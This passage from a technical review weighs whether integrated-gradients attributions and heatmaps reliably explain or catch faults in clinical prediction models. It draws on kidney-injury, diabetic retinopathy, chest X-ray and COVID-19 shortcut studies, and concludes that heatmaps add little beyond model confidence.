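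The attributions don't show which of these the network uses. An auditor could give patients the ZIP codes of other patients with similar medical histories, then count how many would get a different treatment recommendation. Retraining without the ZIP code would show how much it adds to accuracy. If it adds little, the simplest solution is to leave it out.

### A high attribution doesn't mean the feature helps

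A feature can strongly affect a model's predictions without making them more accurate. *A deep-learning algorithm using real-time collected intraoperative vital sign signals* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied kidney injury after major surgery in 110,696 patients at three South Korean hospitals. The network used blood pressure and heart rate for every minute of the operation, and some versions also used information known before surgery. Integrated gradients ranked the vital signs above all other inputs. Park and colleagues conclude that vital signs accounted for most of the models' predictive performance.

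Their own accuracy results suggest otherwise. SPARK is an older risk score based on 11 facts known before the operation. These are the AUROC values for any kidney injury:

| Hospital | SPARK | Vital signs only | Vital signs plus age, sex and kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for development | 0.724 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| First outside hospital | 0.697 | 0.637 | 0.721 |
| Second outside hospital | 0.745 | 0.607 | 0.728 |

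At both outside hospitals, the network did clearly worse than SPARK when it used vital signs alone, and adding three simple facts made it much better. A version that combined the network with a second model and 103 facts known beforehand did best everywhere, so the vital signs may still be useful. But an attribution measures how much a feature changes the score, whether or not the change makes the score more accurate.

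The vital signs may have ranked higher partly because there are so many readings of them. A three-hour operation produces 540 readings, while age is a single number. Park and colleagues ranked inputs by the absolute size of their attributions. If they added absolute values over the readings, 540 attributions alternating between 0.01 and -0.01 would total 5.4, even though they sum to zero.

The second is the length of the operation. The network needs inputs of equal length, so the researchers filled the time after each operation with a constant. The "vital signs" therefore also encode how long the operation lasted, and expected duration is one of the 11 risk factors in SPARK. Researchers could test for this by replacing the readings with steady, normal ones of the same duration. Any accuracy that remained would come from the duration.

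Park and colleagues write that they used the method to "elucidate causal inference", which attributions can't do. They also propose alerts during surgery that would prompt doctors to stabilise blood pressure, although they say the benefit needs further research. The attributions don't show whether stabilising blood pressure would help, because heavy bleeding could cause both the low pressure and the kidney injury.

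### Have attributions exposed a faulty model?

In the four recent studies and the one on kidney injury, nobody reports rejecting or repairing a model because of an attribution. The researchers found the faults they report in other ways. Zheng and colleagues compared how accurately a model predicted cancer within a year in different groups, and found an AUROC of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients. Attributions couldn't have shown this difference, because they don't take account of who got the disease.

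The same study found that nearly half of the patients with a diagnosis code for pancreatic cancer had no confirmed case, so the researchers used a cancer registry instead. If they had trained the model on the codes, the attributions would have faithfully explained predictions of the wrong outcome.

The asthma rule is still the clearest example of a dangerous pattern in patient records, and it came from a system whose rules people could read. The published studies give little evidence that integrated gradients catches faults in practice. This doesn't prove that it can't, since researchers usually publish models they think are good, and a hospital that finds a fault may drop the model without telling anyone.

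### Explaining a rise in risk

A doctor who gets an alert usually wants to know what has changed since the last visit, because the patient's risk may have been high all along. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019), an early study of this question, changes only the baseline in integrated gradients. The new baseline keeps all the results up to the last visit and replaces each later result with the most recent value of that test before the visit.

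In one example, a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, and the aim is to explain the change since 1:30. The baseline repeats the 1 pm reading at 2 and 3 pm, so it is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Only the last two readings differ from the baseline, so only they can get a nonzero attribution.

The baseline includes the same tests at the same times as the real record, so an auditor would miss any reliance on how often staff order tests. The attributions may also explain only part of the rise in predicted risk. For example, if the risk rose from 20% to 35% and the network gives 26% for the baseline record, the attributions sum to 9 percentage points. The other 6 come from the extra tests and the passage of time.

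An intensive care doctor and two medical students judged the results for 40 alerts. For each alert, every method picked three recent measurements, and the judges decided whether these showed that the patient had got worse. They accepted 57% of the picks from integrated gradients and 24% of random picks. They also accepted 52% of the picks from each of three simpler statistical methods, which are based on how strongly each value is associated with death. The uncertainty was about ten points either way, so the study doesn't show that integrated gradients was better than the simpler methods.

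In a second test with a known answer, the researchers trained a network to detect kidney injury, which they defined using only creatinine and urine output. One of these two measurements had the highest attribution in 55% of cases, compared with 53% for the best statistical method and 10% for random picks. In the other 45%, the highest attribution went to a measurement outside the definition, so either the network hadn't learned the rule exactly or the attributions were wrong.

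Hardt and colleagues designed their method to help doctors, and some of their choices would be unsuitable in an audit. They used one model to produce the alerts and another to produce the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. They also restricted the explained model to tests that doctors find easy to interpret. This left out variation in red blood cell size, but an auditor would want to see features like this, which predictive models often use and doctors don't understand well.

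A normal measurement can also be misleading. One dataset linked a normal breath volume of 500 ml to a high risk of death. Doctors often set ventilators to that volume for the most serious cases and may change the setting as patients improve. A high attribution for the volume would therefore reflect the choice of setting, not a problem with the patient's lungs.

### What do the studies report?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions. Three items define the question: the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it represents an absent feature, the path and number of steps, the axioms it satisfies, and the numerical error. The last three concern evidence: a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways the method could fail in that setting. They do not present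 the checklist as an agreed standard, so it would be unfair to treat every omission as misconduct.

Measured against it, the clinical studies leave out a lot. None of the five main texts in the table below gives the number of steps, the completeness gap or the result of a randomisation test, though supplements may contain more. They are also vague about other items:

| Study | Output explained | Baseline | Stability |
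|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Risk score | Not stated | Repeated on US patients |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cancer within 36 months | "Uninformative" | Not reported |
| Kotula and colleagues | The model's output | Not specified | Not reported |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues | Predicted risk | All zeros, given as an example | Not reported |
| Park and colleagues | The model's output | Not stated | Not reported |

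The missing baseline matters most, because readers can't tell which comparison the attributions describe.

Reporting the completeness gap would take one sentence. The checklist includes numerical error but doesn't mention the gap by name. One of its sample reports uses 200 steps and gives an error below 1% relative to a run with 2,000 steps. Averaging over thousands of patients doesn't remove this error if it tends to go in the same direction, as in the earlier example where every estimate was too high.

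Stability matters especially in the kidney study because four of its influential features (anion gap, chloride, bicarbonate and base excess) overlap heavily. Laboratories calculate the anion gap, for example, by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. Retraining the network could therefore easily change how these features rank.

All five studies include some information about how they combined attributions, which is also a checklist item. But the checklist has no item for stating what result would have counted against the model. Researchers could complete all ten items for a network that relies on palliative care referrals and still describe its list of features as consistent with medical knowledge.

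## What have studies in medical imaging found?

Heatmaps have helped doctors a little at best, and they are poor at revealing which predictions are wrong. Researchers can test heatmaps by having specialists mark the signs of disease in an image, then checking whether the highest attributions fall on those signs. They can also show heatmaps to doctors and see whether their diagnoses improve.

### Ten eye doctors, with and without heatmaps

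In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly (one of the method's inventors) and colleagues tested whether integrated gradients helps doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the 2017 paper's medical example. Ten ophthalmologists (five generalists, four retina specialists and one retina specialist in training) graded 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They worked unaided, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with the chart and a heatmap.

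The table gives average results for detecting moderate or worse disease, with 95% confidence intervals. Sensitivity is the share of cases with disease this severe that the readers detected, and specificity is the share of the other cases that they correctly judged not to have it.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
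| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

The grades alone raised sensitivity by 8.1 percentage points, and the heatmap added another 1.2, which is well within the uncertainty. Going by the averages, if 100 out of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, adding the heatmap to the grades would catch about one more of them and cause about five more false alarms.

Sayres and colleagues also measured how often readers chose exactly the right grade out of five. Readers did better with the model's grades than unaided. With both grades and heatmaps, accuracy improved for patients who had retinopathy (P < 0.001) but fell for patients who didn't (P = 0.006). The researchers conclude that for most cases, grades plus heatmap was only as effective as grades alone, so most of the benefit came from the model's predictions.

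The harm to patients without disease matters because they are usually the majority in a screening programme, but it may be temporary. Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) note in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* that the readers' tendency to see disease in healthy eyes faded as they learned to use the heatmaps.

Both kinds of assistance made readers more confident and slower. Reading times fell in every condition during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps, so part of the delay probably came from unfamiliarity. The gain in confidence is less clearly a benefit, because accuracy fell for one group of patients.

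*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), a public account of the study, describes two images that doctors graded better with the network's help. In one, two of three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three doctors who saw the network's predictions caught it. In the other, the network favoured "no disease" but gave some weight to moderate disease, and that was enough for all three assisted doctors to grade it correctly. The assisted doctors saw only the network's grades in both cases, so neither example is evidence for heatmaps.

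*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the study, lists three kinds of case in which adding heatmaps to the grades helped: diseased eyes about which the network was unsure, poor-quality images, and advanced disease with features that readers often overlook, such as scars from laser treatment. Its counts differ slightly from those in the published paper. The findings are plausible, since heatmaps are most useful for pointing out things people miss, but results for subgroups are less certain than the overall result.

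The experiment had no condition with a misleading heatmap, such as one from a different patient's image. So we can't tell whether the accuracy of integrated gradients mattered, or whether any coloured spots would have made the doctors look longer and find more.

### Do the heatmaps cover the lesions?

Van Craenendonck and colleagues compared ten heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, with lesions that two retina specialists had marked. They applied each method to three networks, using 54 images from an Indian eye clinic. To score a heatmap, they divided the image into 100 squares, took the 15 with the most attribution and the 15 with the most marked disease, and computed the share that the two sets had in common. They gave small lesions extra weight so that large ones wouldn't dominate.

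Picking squares at random would score about 0.15. All 30 combinations of network and method did better, scoring between 0.21 and 0.51, but even the best missed about half of the most diseased squares. Grad-CAM scored highest, on a network called VGG16. Integrated gradients was not the best method on any of the three networks. The comparison somewhat favours Grad-CAM, because the researchers tried it on every layer and kept the layer that worked best on these images. On 27 other images, Grad-CAM scored 0.48.

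A heatmap with a low score may still accurately show what the network used. The specialists had marked only four types of lesion, and a network might legitimately use others, such as abnormal new blood vessels. It might also ignore a marked lesion, as one network apparently did with a large bleed.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a network uses the same criteria as doctors. The usual international scale defines each grade by particular signs. Mild disease, for example, means microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and no other signs. The researchers trained a network on 35,126 images, then inspected its heatmaps for 103 images from the Indian clinic. The network graded only half of those 103 correctly.

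The heatmaps often highlighted real lesions even when the grade was wrong. Of 32 eyes with moderate disease, the network graded 6 correctly and 26 incorrectly. Integrated gradients highlighted microaneurysms in 5 of the 6 and in 25 of the 26. The growth of new blood vessels is one defining sign of proliferative disease, the most severe grade. The network graded seven eyes with proliferative disease correctly, and the heatmaps highlighted bleeding in all seven but new vessels in only two. Some kinds of bleeding also define this grade, so the network may have had a valid reason for its grades, but the heatmaps don't show whether it did.

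The attributions also highlighted areas in healthy eyes, often around the optic disc and the macula, which are normal parts of the retina. This may help explain the false alarms in the reader study. According to Biswas and colleagues, the ophthalmologists in that study saw the attributions as a green layer over a grey copy of the image. A reader who expects green to mean disease could easily mistake a highlighted healthy eye for a diseased one.

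The most useful discovery, made by accident, was that the heatmaps highlighted some of the small spots that appeared in the same positions in many of the clinic's images. The spots probably came from dust or smudges on the camera lens. Biswas and colleagues suspect that they contributed to the network's poor results. Painting out the spots and running the network again could test this.

They also automated the comparison, using 1,593 images in which ophthalmologists had outlined the lesions. Among eyes with moderate disease, integrated gradients highlighted bleeding in 84% of those the network graded correctly and 52% of those it graded incorrectly. Eyes with more bleeding may be easier to grade, and larger lesions are easier to hit by chance, so this difference may not mean that heatmaps can separate right from wrong grades. A lesion counted as highlighted if it contained even one of the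 3% of pixels with the highest attributions. If those pixels were scattered at random, a lesion of 100 pixels would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

The best-known benchmark for chest X-rays is CheXlocalize, a set of images from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists outlined each finding. In 2022, Stanford researchers used it to compare seven heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, with a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. All seven methods located findings less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but its overlap with the reference outlines was still about a quarter lower than the radiologists' on average. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

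Later results are similar. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the same benchmark to check whether the highest point of each Grad-CAM heatmap lay inside the outlined finding. It did for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network, the traditional type for images, and 38.1% with a transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. *XBench* (2025) tested on 36 findings seven newer models that learn from images and text together. Training on chest X-rays helped them locate large, well-defined findings, but they still did poorly on small or diffuse lesions.

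Researchers often use this kind of test because it is easy to score, but a hospital needs to know whether the prediction a doctor is looking at is wrong.

### Plausible heatmaps on wrong predictions

In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) worry that reviewers who check a model before a hospital adopts it will take a sensible heatmap as a sign that the prediction is correct. They designed an audit for this problem, applying integrated gradients to three networks and producing 1,528 heatmaps for images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection in which several radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities.

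When the networks were right, little of the attribution fell inside the boxes. The highest reported average was 15.3%. Some overlap is expected by chance: if a box covers 10% of an image, an attribution spread evenly over the image puts 10% of its total inside the box. Zain and colleagues therefore compared each overlap with a calculated chance level.

They then looked at images containing a real abnormality that the network had misidentified. Attribution inside the boxes exceeded the chance level by 9.8%, averaged over the three networks, and this excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. The heatmaps thus tended to highlight something abnormal even though the label was wrong. A reviewer who checked only whether the highlighted area looked diseased could have approved these predictions.

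Zain and colleagues sorted missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the attribution was on the abnormality that the network failed to report, and "blind" misses, where it wasn't. For one of the networks, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The result for enlarged hearts is not very surprising, because the heart is large and in much the same place in every chest X-ray, and a network has to use that region to conclude that the heart is normal.

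Zain and colleagues acknowledge limits to the audit. It used one dataset with coarse boxes, and its rule for choosing which predictions to explain excluded three important findings, including collapsed lung. One network's heatmaps also stayed fairly similar after the researchers scrambled its weights (correlation 0.51), so the results for that network are less trustworthy.

Chapagai and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained two networks on X-rays from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network could flag up to 12 findings per X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

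They scored each heatmap by dividing the share of attribution that fell in the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A score of 1 means the attribution was spread evenly. If plausible heatmaps accompany correct predictions, correct flags should have higher scores than wrong ones. For the convolutional network and Grad-CAM, the table shows the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong flag, in which the correct flag scored higher. Chance is 0.5. The last column makes the same comparison using the network's confidence instead of the heatmap score.

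| Site | Attribution in the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The researchers also tested expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many real images, on a smaller sample. It scored 0.454 at the NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi. With the transformer, every heatmap method scored close to 0.5 at every site.

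An error detector that used both confidence and the heatmap score was hardly better than one that used confidence alone. Chapagai and colleagues rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for any network or site. In Hanoi, adding the heatmap score made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At the NIH, heatmaps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors once confidence was taken into account, so the detector learned to predict more errors for them. In Hanoi, such heatmaps went with fewer errors. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each site.

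In practice, the network's confidence was more useful than its heatmaps for screening out false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most attribution in the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by heatmap left a slightly higher share of false flags than keeping them all.

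This heatmap score is crude, since an attribution can be inside the chest and still be far from the lesion. A radiologist might notice more, but the study included none. Still, completeness gives a reason to expect the result. If a network gives a high score to a disease that isn't there, the attributions must add up to that score minus the baseline's score. Something in the image raised the score, and on a chest X-ray it will usually be in the chest. Chapagai and colleagues make a similar argument about Grad-CAM. In their convolutional network, the map underlying Grad-CAM adds up to the score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor, so they call it a rearrangement of the evidence in the score.

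### The COVID-19 detectors that read the labels

The best-known case of heatmaps helping to expose faulty medical models comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Several groups had reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that they relied mostly on shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

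The problem began with the data, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Other researchers had collected the 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, while the more than 100,000 negative images came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters marking a patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

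DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted these side markers, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers did not stop there. Their other evidence was as follows:

- *New hospitals.* The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. Simpler networks showed the same drop. So did a test that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.
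- *Generated images.* The team trained another network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as real disease would, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.
- *Swapped markers.* Exchanging the side markers of a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected direction. The shift was significantly larger than when the team exchanged random patches of the same size.
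- *Moved shoulders.* Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

The marker-swapping experiment is the strongest evidence that the networks used this particular shortcut, because it changed the suspected feature and had a control. The researchers used the heatmaps to choose what to swap. The study appeared in a journal the following year, according to the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked (Allen School, 2021).

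Testing at a new hospital might not have revealed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both collections. If the disease is more common in men at both hospitals, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the second one. The researchers conclude that developers should explain a model's predictions before using it clinically. But a heatmap may also miss this kind of shortcut, because the signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of the image and no single spot would look suspicious.

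*COVID-Net* reports an earlier audit of a similar model, also called COVID-Net, using an explanation method. In several example X-rays, the method highlighted areas mainly in the lungs. The developers took this as validation that the network was not relying on markers or other improper information. Imaging Technology News later listed COVID-Net among the faulty models and reported that multiple hospitals had deployed it, although it was unclear whether any used it on patients. DeGrave told the outlet that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

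DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks, so their results don't strictly contradict the audit of COVID-Net. But a few heatmaps centred on the lungs are weak evidence that a network ignores the rest of the image, and the audit didn't include an experiment like swapping the markers.

Other COVID-19 studies found similar patterns. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), networks given whole X-rays scored higher than those given only the lungs, but some of their heatmaps hardly touched the lungs. The researchers judged the higher-scoring networks less reliable. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Grad-CAM heatmaps consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs and heart. A finer, gradient-based method also picked out monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations,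 which an auditor who looked only at the coarser Grad-CAM heatmaps could easily overlook.

### The right place can hide the wrong sign

Side markers are easy to recognise as a shortcut because they are outside the lungs, but a shortcut in the same place as the disease is much harder to see. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs, and its heatmap highlights the upper right of the chest. The pocket of air is there, but so is the tube that a doctor inserted to drain it. If the network learned to recognise the tube, it will work well on patients who already have treatment and fail on those who still need it. To find out whether the network relies on the tube, one would have to erase the tube from the image and run the network again.

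Even when the area contains only one object, attributions don't show which property of the pixels mattered. As with the two-drug models, heatmaps can be identical for a network that responds to the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels and one that responds only if both are bright, as in a solid shape.

Heatmaps have a similar limitation in retinopathy grading, where one criterion for severe disease is more than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina. A heatmap that highlights haemorrhages doesn't show whether the network responds to their number or to a few large ones. So even high overlap between a heatmap and an expert's markings supports only a claim about location. Painting out haemorrhages one at a time and observing how the score changes would be more informative.

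### Heatmaps as pointers

A heatmap can be useful to a doctor even if it is a poor explanation. If it draws attention to a lesion the doctor would have missed, the doctor can examine the lesion directly without having to trust the network's reasoning. This makes some of the errors reported in the audit by Zain and colleagues look less serious. When a network misidentifies a real abnormality, a radiologist who follows the heatmap may still find the abnormality and name it correctly.

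The reader study gives this use some support, mainly because readers graded diseased eyes better, but they did worse on healthy ones. A heatmap can also mislead readers by highlighting the wrong area. In the CheXlocalize test by Chapagai and colleagues, the peak of the heatmap lay outside the finding in more than 40% of cases, even with the better network.

Heatmaps are also hard to use for missed findings. If a network misses a finding but its attributions still highlight the relevant area, a heatmap could in principle help a radiologist. But software that shows heatmaps only for the findings it flags would not show that one, and showing a heatmap for every finding on every X-ray would make the useful ones hard to spot. Chapagai and colleagues found that the convolutional network's attributions were more concentrated in the chest for missed findings than for absent ones. The network's score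 already contained most of this information, though, because many of the misses scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would be a simpler way to catch those.

Heatmaps also don't seem to protect doctors from a bad model. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset the harm.

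If a heatmap is meant to direct doctors' attention, it should be compared with other ways of doing so, such as a network trained to draw boxes around lesions, on whether it helps doctors find more disease without raising more false alarms. A screening programme could also try showing heatmaps only when the network predicts disease, which would spare most healthy patients the effect that Sayres and colleagues observed.
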